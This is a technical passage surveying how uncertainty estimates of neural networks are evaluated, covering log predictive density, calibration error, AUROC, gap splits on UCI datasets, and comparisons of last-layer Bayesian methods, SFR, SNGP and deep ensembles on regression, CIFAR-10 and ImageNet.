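Because the penalty grows with the square of the error, one bad prediction can reverse the ranking. Suppose 99 errors are 0.1 and one is 10. The confident model scores −200 on that point, and its average falls to −2.25, below the cautious model's −1.74. Deshpande and colleagues recommend reporting an approximate 95% interval of the average ± $2s/\sqrt{N}$, where $s$ is the sample standard deviation of the $N$ scores. For the confident model, this interval is −2.25 ± 4.0, which is too wide to rank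 the models.

In *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) trained small networks on a wavy curve with only two training points in the middle third of its range. Their reference was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method that comes close to the exact posterior. HMC had a test log predictive density of −1.40, and a deep ensemble had −6.65. Yet their typical errors were similar (0.85 and 0.90), and their 95% intervals contained similar shares of the test points (86% and 84%). A few points far outside the ensemble's intervals would explain the gap. Probabilistic backpropagation, a fast approximation whose intervals contained only 32% of the points, scored −106.78.

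### Does a higher score mean better uncertainty?

On another dataset, the same fast approximation, probabilistic backpropagation, scored higher than the reference, HMC. Yao and colleagues trained networks on a cubic curve, $y = 0.1x^3$ plus noise, with no training points between −1 and 1. Both methods predicted the same mean. HMC's error bars widened in the gap, while those of probabilistic backpropagation stayed far too narrow. On test points from −4 to 4, probabilistic backpropagation had a log predictive density of −0.25, compared with −0.42 for HMC.

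The curve happens to be almost flat in the gap, so the narrow error bars did no harm. If it had a bump there, they could have greatly lowered the log predictive density. About a quarter of the test points fell in the gap, but they all lay on the same curve, so they are closer to one trial than to fifty. The same caution applies to gap splits, which hold out the middle range of a variable in a real dataset.

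Yao and colleagues conclude that test log predictive density may be a good way to choose between models but is unreliable for judging how closely a method approximates the posterior. Deshpande and colleagues reach the same conclusion with even simpler models. In one example, they fitted a straight line to 100 points, assuming a noise variance of 1 when the true variance was larger and changed with the input. When they inflated the variance of an accurate posterior approximation, the score rose because the extra uncertainty about the line made up for the missing noise. The 95% interval for the slope was 0.63 to 1.07 under the exact posterior, but −0.29 to 1.99 under the approximation with the highest score. The second interval includes zero, so a scientist relying on it would be unsure whether the two variables were related.

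This example matters for Gaussian-process methods because the score depends only on the total predictive distribution. A last layer that widens the error bars can therefore improve the score by compensating for a poor noise estimate, even if its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is no better.

Tuning a method by its score can make this worse. Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to curved data with SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through. The learning rate with the best score gave the worst approximation of the posterior. The approximation's 95% interval for the slope ran from −4.46 to 0.74, while the posterior's ran from −1.96 to −1.79.

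Test log predictive density can mislead even when the model is correct. When Deshpande and colleagues used ten points from a truly linear relationship and the right noise variance, some inflated approximations outscored the exact posterior. This is consistent with the statement in *JUCAL* (2026) that the exact posterior's predictions have the best expected score, because that expectation averages over all the relationships possible under the prior. Deshpande and colleagues tested only one, with weights that were rather unlikely under their prior. A benchmark with one dataset also tests only one relationship, so an approximation can outscore the exact posterior there too.

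A higher test log predictive density does not guarantee smaller errors either. Deshpande and colleagues generated data with heavy-tailed noise and fitted two models to 100,000 points. The first had the right line but assumed Gaussian noise, while the second had the right kind of noise but an intercept fixed 0.45 too high. The second model scored better, −1.389 against −1.420, yet its root mean square error was larger, 1.025 against 1.000. They still consider the score a compelling choice for prediction, as long as it matches the purpose of the analysis.

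### Calibration error and unfamiliar inputs

Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, can also mislead when used alone, as Scannell and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 photographs show. The first row below gives results for a diagonal Laplace approximation that puts sampled weights into the original network, without retuning the prior precision.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLPD |
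|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal Laplace | 10.1% | 0.06 | 2.37 |
| SFR, 3,200 inducing points | 78.5% | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Plain network | 77.0% | 0.04 | 0.69 |

The Laplace approximation is no more accurate than random guessing, yet it has a lower calibration error than SFR because its confidence and accuracy are both close to 10%. The failure shows in the NLPD, since giving all ten classes equal probability would score 2.30.

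Neither measure works for inputs from unknown classes, such as a letter given to a digit classifier, because the model assigns no probability to the true label. Treating the missing probability as zero would give every model a score of minus infinity. Corrupted photographs of known objects don't have this problem, because their labels are still among the model's outputs.

For unknown classes, researchers instead test whether uncertainty is higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Scannell and colleagues measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predictive distribution, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is largest when all classes are equally probable. The usual summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is chance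 and 1 is perfect. If two unfamiliar inputs have uncertainties of 0.3 and 0.7, and three familiar ones have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the unfamiliar input has the higher uncertainty in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. The 96% rates for house numbers in the section on feature collapse are AUROCs.

AUROC depends only on how the uncertainties are ranked, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged. It can also rank methods differently from NLPD. For networks trained on images of clothing, Scannell and colleagues found that a plain network had a better NLPD than SFR (0.23 against 0.29) but was worse at detecting images of digits (AUROC of 0.83 against 0.96).

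Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain part of this disagreement. The best possible detector of unfamiliar inputs ranks them by $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, how common an input is in the unfamiliar data relative to the familiar data. This ratio doesn't involve labels. They define epistemic uncertainty as the part of the expected loss that a perfect predictor would avoid. More training data would reduce that loss but leave the ratio unchanged.

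They then ranked fourteen methods, including a last-layer Laplace approximation and SNGP, on CIFAR-10 test images that each had about fifty human labels, which stood in for the true class probabilities. How well a method identified avoidable loss was almost unrelated to how well it detected unfamiliar images. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images were similar to CIFAR-10 and 0.04 when they were very different. This is probably not due to chance, because repeating the avoidable-loss test with another random start gave nearly the same ranking (0.93). On a dataset of faces the two rankings agreed more, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47. A high AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images is therefore weak evidence that a method can identify where its predictions on familiar data could improve. Risk-coverage curves, which track the error rate as a model rejects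 more inputs, are a more direct test of the decision to reject.

### Predicting several outcomes together

All the measures so far treat test points one at a time. A joint predictive distribution gives probabilities to combinations of outputs for several inputs:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_\tau \mid x_1, \dots, x_\tau, \mathcal{D}) = \int \prod_{t=1}^{\tau} p(y_t \mid x_t, w)\; p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

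*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between single and joint predictions with two coins. One is fair, and the other always lands on the same side, which is equally likely to be heads or tails. For a single toss, the predicted probability of heads is 50% for both coins. For two tosses, the fair coin has a 25% chance of each of the four combinations, while the other has a 50% chance of two heads and a 50% chance of two tails. If both tosses come up heads, the joint log score is −1.39 for the fair coin and −0.69 for the other.

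A joint log probability is also the sum of the scores a model would get by predicting each outcome in turn and learning from it before predicting the next, so it measures how well the model would learn. A plain network treats the outcomes as independent, whereas a Bayesian last layer gives two outputs a covariance of $\phi(x_1)^\top V \phi(x_2)$. In the earlier numerical example, two noisy observations at the unfamiliar features (0, 1) would have a correlation of 0.8. A plain network with the same total variance would get the same score on each observation alone, but would give the two a correlation of zero.

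Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, argue that good decisions often require joint predictions of several outcomes. Suppose 99 slot machines are known to pay out half the time, and a hundredth pays either always or never, with equal probability. An agent can try the hundredth machine once, then stay with it if it pays and switch to another if it doesn't. Over many plays, this strategy averages about 0.75 payouts per play, compared with 0.5 for ignoring that machine. An agent that sees only single-play predictions sees a 50% chance of a payout on every machine, so it has no reason to try the hundredth first.

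They also bound the total reward that an agent loses over $T$ plays, relative to always choosing the best of $K$ actions:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} K T \log K} + \left( \frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}} + \sqrt{2\varepsilon} \right) T.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the KL error of joint predictions of $\tau$ outcomes per action. If the predictions are perfect and $\tau$ is very large, only the first term remains, and the loss per play shrinks towards zero. For small $\tau$, however, the bound guarantees nothing. With ten actions and $\tau = 10$, the middle term alone is 2.2 per play, but an agent can lose at most 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require $\tau = 5{,}000$.

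The case for short joint predictions therefore rests on experiments. Osband and colleagues compared seven methods on random two-class problems. All seven had accuracy between 79.0% and 79.6% and a KL error between 0.122 and 0.130 for single predictions. For ten predictions scored jointly, the error ranged from 0.95 to 1.38. A deep ensemble, at 1.36, was barely better than a plain network, at 1.37. A version of the ensemble that reached 1.02 differed mainly by adding a fixed random network to each member, which keeps the members different where data are scarce. When six of the methods guided choices among 1,000 actions, the joint error correlated strongly with lost reward, but the single-prediction error did not correlate significantly.

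The problems were synthetic, generated by random networks much like the ones under test. Osband and colleagues also tried a deep kernel method but left it out of the comparison because it did worse than the others, so a method that can compute a joint distribution does not necessarily compute an accurate one.

Wang and colleagues objected in a 2021 study that single-prediction scores almost entirely determine joint scores in practice. That is plausible for unrelated test inputs, because their outputs are nearly independent. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) instead uses dyadic sampling, which draws all ten inputs in a batch from just two, so the outcomes depend heavily on one another.

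## How do these methods score on splits that leave out part of the data?

Researchers usually compare regression methods on small public datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI), such as one that relates the strength of concrete to its ingredients. They normally set aside a random tenth of the rows for testing. Most test rows then have close neighbours in the training set, so a method's score doesn't suffer if its error bars are just as narrow far from the data. Testing for this flaw requires leaving out a whole region of inputs.

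Random splits are still common. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) reports results on 20 random splits of each dataset. *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also uses random splits, and warns that its results are not directly comparable with those in other papers because performance can vary significantly between splits.

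### Gap splits

In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), Foong, Li and colleagues introduced a harder test. They sorted the rows of a dataset by one input variable, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third. They repeated this for every input variable, so a dataset with eight inputs gives eight gap splits. Most of the datasets are small. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) lists eight of the usual ones, ranging from 308 rows (yacht) to 11,934 (naval). A gap split of the yacht data leaves about 205 rows for training and 103 for testing.

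Foong and colleagues compared plain networks with four approximations to the posterior over all the weights. The networks had one or two hidden layers of 50 units. Mean-field variational inference fits an independent Gaussian to each weight. Full-covariance variational inference also models correlations between the weights. Linearised Laplace is described in the section on sparse Gaussian processes. Sampled Laplace draws weights from the same Gaussian and uses them in the original network.

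The table gives the average test log predictive density in nats (natural-log units), where higher is better. These networks had one hidden layer with tanh activations. Foong and colleagues used tanh for the Laplace methods because it is smooth, whereas a ReLU network's derivatives jump at its kinks, making the error bars jump too.

| Method | Energy, random | Energy, gap | Naval, random | Naval, gap |
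|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | −1.12 | −104.5 | 5.48 | −260.3 |
| Mean-field variational | −0.82 | −100.2 | 5.79 | −385.3 |
| Full-covariance variational | −1.76 | −9.2 | 3.37 | 2.2 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.82 | −6.5 | 6.40 | −15.7 |
| Sampled Laplace | −2.77 | −14.1 | 3.19 | 2.2 |

Across all nine datasets, mean-field variational inference and linearised Laplace did best on the random splits. But on the gap splits for energy and naval, mean-field variational inference failed about as badly as the plain network. Linearised Laplace beat the plain network by 98 nats on energy and 245 on naval.

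Differences this large mean the error bars were far too narrow. If the plain network is well calibrated on the random naval splits, its score of 5.48 implies a standard deviation of about 0.001. If its error bars are just as narrow in the gap, a score of −260 corresponds to typical errors of about 23 standard deviations.

Foong and colleagues conclude that only linearised Laplace did well on the random splits and avoided catastrophic results on the gap splits. But its score on the naval dataset still fell by 22 nats on the gap splits. Full-covariance variational inference and sampled Laplace did much better there, although they scored about 3 nats lower on the random splits.

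The contrast also depends on two datasets, energy and naval. Without them, linearised Laplace and mean-field variational inference performed about equally well on the gap splits. On the wine data, the plain network scored −0.99 on the random splits and −0.97 on the gap splits, so leaving out the middle third made the task no harder. On the energy data, a few splits probably account for most of the failure. The plain network's average of −104.5 has a standard error of 61.6, which is roughly what we would expect if two or three of the eight splits had extremely poor scores and the rest had ordinary ones.

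### Why independent weights cannot widen the error bars in a gap

Part of the failure of mean-field variational inference has a mathematical explanation. Foong and colleagues considered a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, fixed input weights, and output weights that vary independently. Hidden unit $i$ has the value $\max\{0, a_i(x)\}$, where $a_i(x) = u_i^\top x + v_i$. If its output weight has variance $s_i^2$ and the constant term has variance $s_b^2$, the epistemic variance of the output is

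$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i s_i^2 \max\{0, a_i(x)\}^2 + s_b^2.$$

Independence removes all the cross terms between units. Writing $\phi$ for the ReLU function, the matrix of second derivatives of this variance is

$$\sum_i 2 s_i^2 \left[ \phi(a_i)\,\phi''(a_i) + \phi'(a_i)^2 \right] u_i u_i^\top.$$

The bracket is 1 where a unit is active and 0 where it is inactive. The ReLU has no derivative at its kink, so the proof replaces it with smooth functions that approach it and have a non-negative second derivative. The coefficients in the sum are then all non-negative, so the variance is a convex function of the input. A convex function's value at the midpoint between two inputs is at most the average of its values at those inputs, so the variance cannot be low in two regions and higher between them.

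The proof does not cover a last layer with a full covariance matrix, because its variance, $\phi^\top V \phi$, includes cross terms that can be negative. An example is the network $f(x) = w_1 \max\{0, x + 1\} + w_2 \max\{0, x\}$, with a prior variance of 1 for each weight and four observations at $x = 1$ with noise variance 0.25. The output at $x = -1$ is always zero, so there is no uncertainty there. The table compares the exact posterior with the best approximation that treats the weights as independent.

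| Input | Variance, full covariance | Variance, independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The observations constrain only the combination $2w_1 + w_2$. Under the exact posterior, a higher $w_1$ goes with a lower $w_2$, which leaves the output at 1 almost unchanged but moves the output at 0. If the weights are independent, $w_2$ doesn't compensate for a change in $w_1$, so both weights need a small variance to fit the data.

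A full covariance allows wider error bars in a gap but does not guarantee them. In the example, the rise depends on the kink at $x = 0$. Where no unit has a kink, the features are linear in the input and $\phi^\top V \phi$ is also convex. A last layer on a ReLU network therefore needs features that bend inside the gap to widen the error bars there, but the gap has no training points to encourage such bends.

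Foong and colleagues checked the theory on a one-dimensional problem with two clusters of training points. Bayesian linear regression on the last layer gave wider error bars between the clusters, but treating the output weights as independent did not. Mean-field variational inference over all the weights also failed to widen them. The proof doesn't cover that case or deeper networks, but it is a reason for caution about last-layer methods that save memory by keeping only the diagonal of the covariance matrix.

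### The neural linear model on the same splits

Ober and Rasmussen used the same gap splits and ReLU networks of the same size to compare the ways of training a neural linear model described earlier. They tuned most of the models with 50 rounds of Bayesian optimisation on validation data, but the version that set its noise prior by marginal likelihood needed only a search over learning rates. The scores below are for networks with two hidden layers.

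| Training | Naval, random | Naval, gap | Energy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.70 | −61.2 | −6.6 |
| Bayesian last layer on the plain network's features | 6.65 | −41.7 | −5.9 |
| Marginal likelihood with a weight penalty | 8.58 | −12,294.5 | −95.8 |
| Noise prior, set by marginal likelihood | 8.61 | −5.8 | −4.2 |
| Noise prior, tuned on validation data | 7.96 | −2.3 | −3.9 |

The penalised marginal likelihood had nearly the best score on the random naval splits and by far the worst on the gap splits. Its predictions in the gap were more accurate than the plain network's, with a root mean square error of about 0.01 compared with 0.03, so the poor score came from its error bars. This is consistent with the overfitting that Ober and Rasmussen warned about.

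Putting a prior on the noise variance prevented the worst failures. Ober and Rasmussen call the tuned two-layer version the best on the gap splits, but in their results the one-layer version scored higher on naval (−1.2), energy (−3.8) and four other datasets. The two-layer version also scored lower than a plain network on some datasets, including concrete (−4.22 compared with −3.60).

Tuning changed the plain network's results just as much. With one hidden layer of ReLU units, the plain network scored −886 on the naval gap splits in Foong and colleagues' experiments and −12 in Ober and Rasmussen's, which searched more widely over the weight penalty and learning rates. The tuned network's score was slightly better than the −15.7 that Foong and colleagues reported for linearised Laplace, and it was also ahead on energy (−4.1 compared with −6.5). Much of the gap that Foong and colleagues found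 between the two methods may therefore reflect how the plain networks were trained. With two hidden layers, the tuned plain network still scored well below linearised Laplace (−61 compared with −21).

Ober and Rasmussen also tried settings a practitioner might choose by intuition. The two-layer model with a fixed noise prior kept its scores of −3.8 and −1.1 on the energy and naval gap splits. On the wine data, however, its score fell from −0.97 to −5.2 on the gap splits and from −0.98 to −12.5 on the random splits. For this model, tuning mattered more for preventing ordinary overfitting than for widening error bars in the gaps.

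Mean-field variational inference did reasonably well on the random splits without tuning, but with one hidden layer it scored −1,318 on the naval gap splits. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions made with different units randomly removed, scored 2.5 on those splits, higher than any neural linear model. But it scored −21 on the energy gap splits, so the ranking can reverse between datasets.

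### Do the error bars widen in the gap?

A method can score well on a gap split without recognising the gap if its error bars are wide everywhere. *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Lorsung, 2021) therefore compared the average epistemic uncertainty inside and outside the gap, using six gaps in three datasets. It applied a lenient threshold, counting a gap as detected if the increase inside the gap was at least one standard deviation above zero.

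Of the six gaps, an ordinary neural linear model detected one, SNGP none, a Gaussian process four, and an ensemble and Lorsung's own method, LUNA, five each. LUNA trains several output layers on the same features and penalises pairs whose predictions respond to the input in similar ways. For regressors $f_i$ and $f_j$, the penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients with respect to the input, which is 1 if the gradients are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. This encourages the network to learn features that allow different predictions away from the data. After training, LUNA discards the output layers and fits a Bayesian linear regression to the features.

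The improvement barely changed the log predictive density. When the gap was in the amount of superplasticiser in concrete, LUNA's epistemic uncertainty was 416% higher inside the gap than outside, compared with 4.5% for the ordinary model. Yet LUNA's log predictive density in the gap was −4.28, and the ordinary model's was −4.29. LUNA's larger errors there probably offset the benefit of its wider error bars. Its root mean square error was 10.1, compared with 8.5 for the ordinary model.

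In a synthetic test, Lorsung placed training points between distances of 1 and 2 from the origin and left the centre empty. With one input variable, nearly every method behaved like a Gaussian process. With three, the neural linear model and SNGP lost almost all their uncertainty in the centre, while ensembles greatly overestimated the uncertainty there. Only LUNA stayed close to the Gaussian process. Real datasets have more inputs than this, so success on a one-dimensional curve is weak evidence that a method will work on them.

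*Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues, 2022) changes the prior instead of the features. It gives every weight a prior standard deviation of $\sigma_0 + c\,d(x)$, where $d(x)$ is the distance from the input's features to those of the nearest training point and $c$ is a constant chosen after training. At the training points $d$ is zero, so the usual posterior still applies there and the network needs no retraining. This greatly improved the results of variational inference on the naval gap dataset but changed them very little on the other four, including energy. Because the method measures distance between features, it could still miss a gap if the features collapse.

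### Narrower gaps and recent tests

The width of the gap also seems to matter. Rønning, Nalisnick and colleagues (2025), in *ELBOing Stein*, tested networks with one hidden layer on only the middle 10% of each variable. On the naval data, their plain network had an NLPD of −4.5 for both the random and the narrow-gap splits, so the failure that dominated the earlier results did not occur. Mean-field variational inference had an NLPD of −3.4 on both. On the yacht data, the plain network's NLPD rose from 2.2 on the random splits to 78.9 on the narrow-gap splits, while that of mean-field variational inference rose only from 1.4 to 1.5.

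Rønning and colleagues' reference method, a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, had the worst result on the naval dataset. Its NLPD rose from −3.2 on the random splits to 1,095 in the narrow gap. Its root mean square error there was 0.7, while the other methods had errors close to zero. The sampler may not have converged, since Rønning and colleagues note that it converges much more slowly than variational methods. A failure on a gap split can therefore come from the computation rather than the model.

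Recent comparisons of last-layer and sparse methods mostly do not score them on splits that leave out part of the data. In the UCI regression tests of *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, the last-layer model sometimes had better NLPD and calibration than the model that includes every weight. On a cubic curve with a gap, both models' error bars grew with distance from the training points. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* reports better NLPD than VaLLA and several last-layer Laplace methods on three regression datasets, but it used the original train and test splits, which do not isolate performance in a gap.

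*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses gap splits, ten for each of eight UCI datasets. It measures the correlation between the predicted standard deviation and the size of the error, rather than relying on log density. A correlation lies between −1 and 1, so one very bad split cannot dominate the average. To reduce the effect of noise in the outcomes, the paper measures errors against the predictions of a network trained on the whole dataset, so the result also depends on how good that network is.

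### Tuning without data from the gap

Gap splits mainly test interpolation, because the test rows lie between training rows on the chosen variable. These splits do not test how a model performs beyond the range of the data. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* also tests prediction beyond the training period on two time series, training on the first 70% of the data and testing on the last 20%.

The distinction is less clear in feature space. Fiedler and Lucia note that an input between two training points can still have features outside the region the training features cover. They prove that a Bayesian last layer's variance for such inputs depends strongly on $\alpha$, the ratio of the prior variance to the noise variance. The training data provide little information about this ratio, because the features of every training point lie inside the region by definition.

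In an example with three training points, Fiedler and Lucia raised $\alpha$ above the value that maximised the marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood barely changed and the log density of the training points stayed the same, but the log density of the test points rose significantly. Beyond a certain $\alpha$, the error bars became too wide and the test log density fell again. They therefore recommend choosing $\alpha$ on separate validation data.

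Tuning on validation data works only if that data contains inputs unlike the training set. Foong and colleagues took their validation data from the outer two thirds of each dataset, so it included no rows from the gap. A method tuned this way can fit the width of its error bars to familiar data, but their width in the gap depends largely on its prior and the features it happens to learn.

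## Do these methods beat a plain network or an ensemble on images and text?

On images, last-layer and sparse Gaussian-process methods sometimes beat a plain network and sometimes do worse, while deep ensembles have been more reliable at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The results depend heavily on the prior precision, the inverse of the weights' variance before any data arrive. On text, Bayesian last layers have made fine-tuned language models much better calibrated, but so has a Laplace approximation added after ordinary training.

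### SFR on clothing and small photographs

Scannell and colleagues tested SFR, which converts a trained network into a sparse Gaussian process, on Fashion-MNIST's clothing images and CIFAR-10's photographs. They used a network with three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, and averaged every result over five random starts. To test how well the method detects inputs unlike the training data, they gave the clothing network handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 network house numbers.

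In the table, an arrow separates the results before and after tuning the prior precision. "Centred on network" means the Gaussian process keeps the network's output as its mean.

| Method | Clothing NLPD | Clothing AUROC | CIFAR-10 NLPD | CIFAR-10 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Sampled Laplace, diagonal | 2.42 → 1.88 | 0.50 → 0.64 | 2.37 → 2.13 | 0.48 → 0.39 |
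| Sampled Laplace, Kronecker | 2.39 → 1.39 | 0.51 → 0.92 | 2.36 → 2.13 | 0.49 → 0.35 |
| Linearised Laplace, diagonal | 1.66 → 0.52 | 0.67 → 0.96 | 1.33 → 0.74 | 0.82 → 0.81 |
| Linearised Laplace, Kronecker | 1.09 → 0.25 | 0.96 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 0.69 | 0.64 → 0.82 |
| Gaussian process on 3,200 training points | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 1.08 → 1.08 | 0.75 → 0.75 |
| The same, centred on network | 0.47 → 0.23 | 0.97 → 0.87 | 0.90 → 0.68 | 0.79 → 0.84 |
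| SFR, 3,200 inducing points | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.70 | 0.79 → 0.82 |
| SFR centred on network, 512 inducing points | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.97 → 0.85 | 0.89 → 0.68 | 0.79 → 0.84 |

Before tuning, the plain network had the best NLPD on both datasets. SFR had an advantage in detecting digits among clothing images, but it was worse than the plain network at detecting house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.85.

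As in the tests on small datasets, SFR beat the Gaussian process that discards most of the training data. With 512 inducing points, SFR had an accuracy of 91% and an NLPD of 0.38 on clothing images, compared with 48% and 1.83 for a Gaussian process on 512 training points.

### What tuning the prior precision does

Researchers tune the prior precision by keeping the trained weights and choosing the value with the best NLPD on validation data. Scannell and colleagues point out that this technically invalidates the method, because the weights that were most probable under the training prior are no longer the most probable under a different one. Tuning can still help a lot in practice. On the clothing data, it cut the NLPD of the Kronecker version of linearised Laplace from 1.09 to 0.25.

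A higher prior precision narrows the error bars, especially where the data provide little information. In the earlier two-class example, a score of 4 with a variance of 10 gave a confidence of 86%. If that variance comes almost entirely from the prior, multiplying the prior precision by 10 reduces the variance to about 1 and raises the confidence to 97%. Multiplying the precision by 100 instead raises the confidence to 98%, the same as the plain network's.

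When the mean is the network's own output, a very high prior precision reduces the method to the plain network. Tuning the precision can therefore match the plain network's NLPD simply by removing nearly all the epistemic uncertainty.

This seems to be roughly what happened to the Gaussian process centred on the network. On clothing, its NLPD improved from 0.47 to 0.23, matching the plain network's, while its AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.87, closer to the plain network's 0.83. On CIFAR-10, its NLPD improved from 0.90 to 0.68 and its AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.84, closer to the plain network's 0.85. Removing most of the extra uncertainty made detection worse on clothing, where that uncertainty had helped, and better on CIFAR-10, where it had done harm.

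The diagonal version of linearised Laplace did not follow this pattern on clothing images. Tuning raised its AUROC from 0.67 to 0.96, well above the plain network's. But its NLPD was still 0.52, which suggests the search stopped while the error bars were wide. Scannell and colleagues tuned the Laplace methods with a software library's built-in procedure, but tuned SFR with 20 trials of Bayesian optimisation.

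SFR itself changed little on these images. Its mean is inversely proportional to the prior precision, so raising the precision narrows the error bars but also pulls the scores towards zero. Raising the precision therefore cannot turn SFR back into the plain network.

Scannell and colleagues say that SFR has the advantage of performing well without tuning, but their results on small datasets only partly support this. On a dataset of digits, SFR had an NLPD of 1.07 without tuning and 0.11 with it, compared with 0.09 for the plain network. On a dataset of vehicles, tuning reduced SFR's NLPD from 0.72 to 0.35, the same as the plain network's.

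Leaving the prior precision untuned can also make the probabilities considerably less accurate. An NLPD of 0.47 means the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct classes is 63%, while an NLPD of 0.23 means 79%. The tuned version is clearly better for a system that receives only images of clothing. If digits turn up often and mistakes on them are serious, the untuned version may be the better choice despite its less accurate probabilities.

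A system could also take its probabilities from the tuned version and its warnings from the untuned one. But this would have worked badly on CIFAR-10, where the untuned version was the worse detector. As with gap splits, validation data drawn only from familiar inputs cannot show which version is the better detector.

### SNGP and variational last layers against ensembles

SNGP and variational Bayesian last layers both outperformed plain networks in results reported by their developers. For variational last layers, Harrison and colleagues reported better accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs.

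A broader comparison from November 2026 is less favourable. Hofman and colleagues used their software package, *probly*, to test 23 methods with the same networks and data. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 20 epochs. Each ensemble had ten members, and the results are averages over three runs.

For methods that produce several predictions per input, such as an ensemble or a last layer with sampled weights, they measured epistemic uncertainty as

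$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^M H(p_m),$$

where $H$ is entropy, $p_m$ is one of the $M$ predictions and $\bar p$ is their average. If two predictions give the same class 90% and 60%, this difference is 0.06. If they give it 90% and 10%, it is 0.37.

The table shows AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10, the similar images come from CIFAR-100, which has other classes of everyday objects, and the different images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the similar images show objects outside its 1,000 classes, and the different images are textures and photographs of plants and animals from the website iNaturalist.

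| Method | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, different | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Variational last layer | 0.812 | 0.861 | 0.683 | 0.708 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

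In all four columns, the ensemble did better than the plain network, while SNGP and the variational last layer did worse. The ensemble's lead on similar images for ImageNet was only 0.006. The Laplace approximation matched the ensemble on ImageNet but did slightly worse than the plain network on CIFAR-10. Training an ensemble on ImageNet took about 25 hours, compared with about 3 hours for a single model.

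Temperature scaling also beat the plain network in every column, even though it only divides all the scores by one constant. This can change which inputs have the highest entropy only when there are more than two classes, because the constant affects an input with one close rival class differently from an input with many distant ones. A comparison with an untuned plain network can therefore make a more elaborate method look better than it is.

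SNGP also performed worse in Hofman and colleagues' experiments than in those of its developers, Liu and colleagues. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and shown images of house numbers, Hofman and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.88, compared with the 0.96 Liu and colleagues reported. Differences in architecture, training or the measure of uncertainty could all contribute to the gap.

On ImageNet, starting from weights trained without SNGP's constraint on the hidden layers may have hurt its performance. That cannot explain the result on CIFAR-10, where training began from scratch. Hofman and colleagues also limited each layer's spectral norm to 6, whereas the guarantee against feature collapse holds for norms below 1. A stricter limit might not have helped, given Postels and colleagues' results on rotated digits.

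The variational last layer used only a diagonal covariance on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it used a full covariance for each class and still did worse than the plain network. This may be because a last layer gives small error bars to unfamiliar images that activate few features.

### How the choice of uncertainty measure changes the ranking

Hofman and colleagues repeated the detection tests with other measures of epistemic uncertainty, including one based on how much the sampled predictions disagree about the most probable class. With this measure, SNGP's AUROC for separating ImageNet from iNaturalist fell from 0.78 to 0.51, close to chance, while the ensemble's fell only from 0.82 to 0.75. The measure is zero whenever all the predictions favour the same class, even if one gives that class 90% and another 60%. SNGP's sampled predictions seldom disagree about the class, so most images score zero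 and the measure can't rank them against each other.

A different uncertainty measure improved the ensemble without further training. It takes the lowest and highest probability that the ten networks give each class and calculates how much the entropy could vary within those limits. This raised the ensemble's AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from very different ones from 0.928 to 0.952. That gain of 0.024 was larger than the ensemble's original lead of 0.016 over the plain network.

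A single network can also do well on CIFAR-10 without a Gaussian process. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) constrains the hidden layers much as SNGP does, but then fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and measures how improbable a new input's features are. It scored 0.899 on similar images and 0.935 on different ones, about the same as the ensemble. On ImageNet, its AUROC for similar images was 0.681, well below the plain network's 0.777. Good results on CIFAR-10's ten classes of small photographs are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a thousand classes.

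### Choosing which images to label

Hofman and colleagues also tested active learning, in which a model chooses which images people should label next. Each CIFAR-10 run started with 1,000 labelled images and added 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. They scored each method by its average accuracy over the run.

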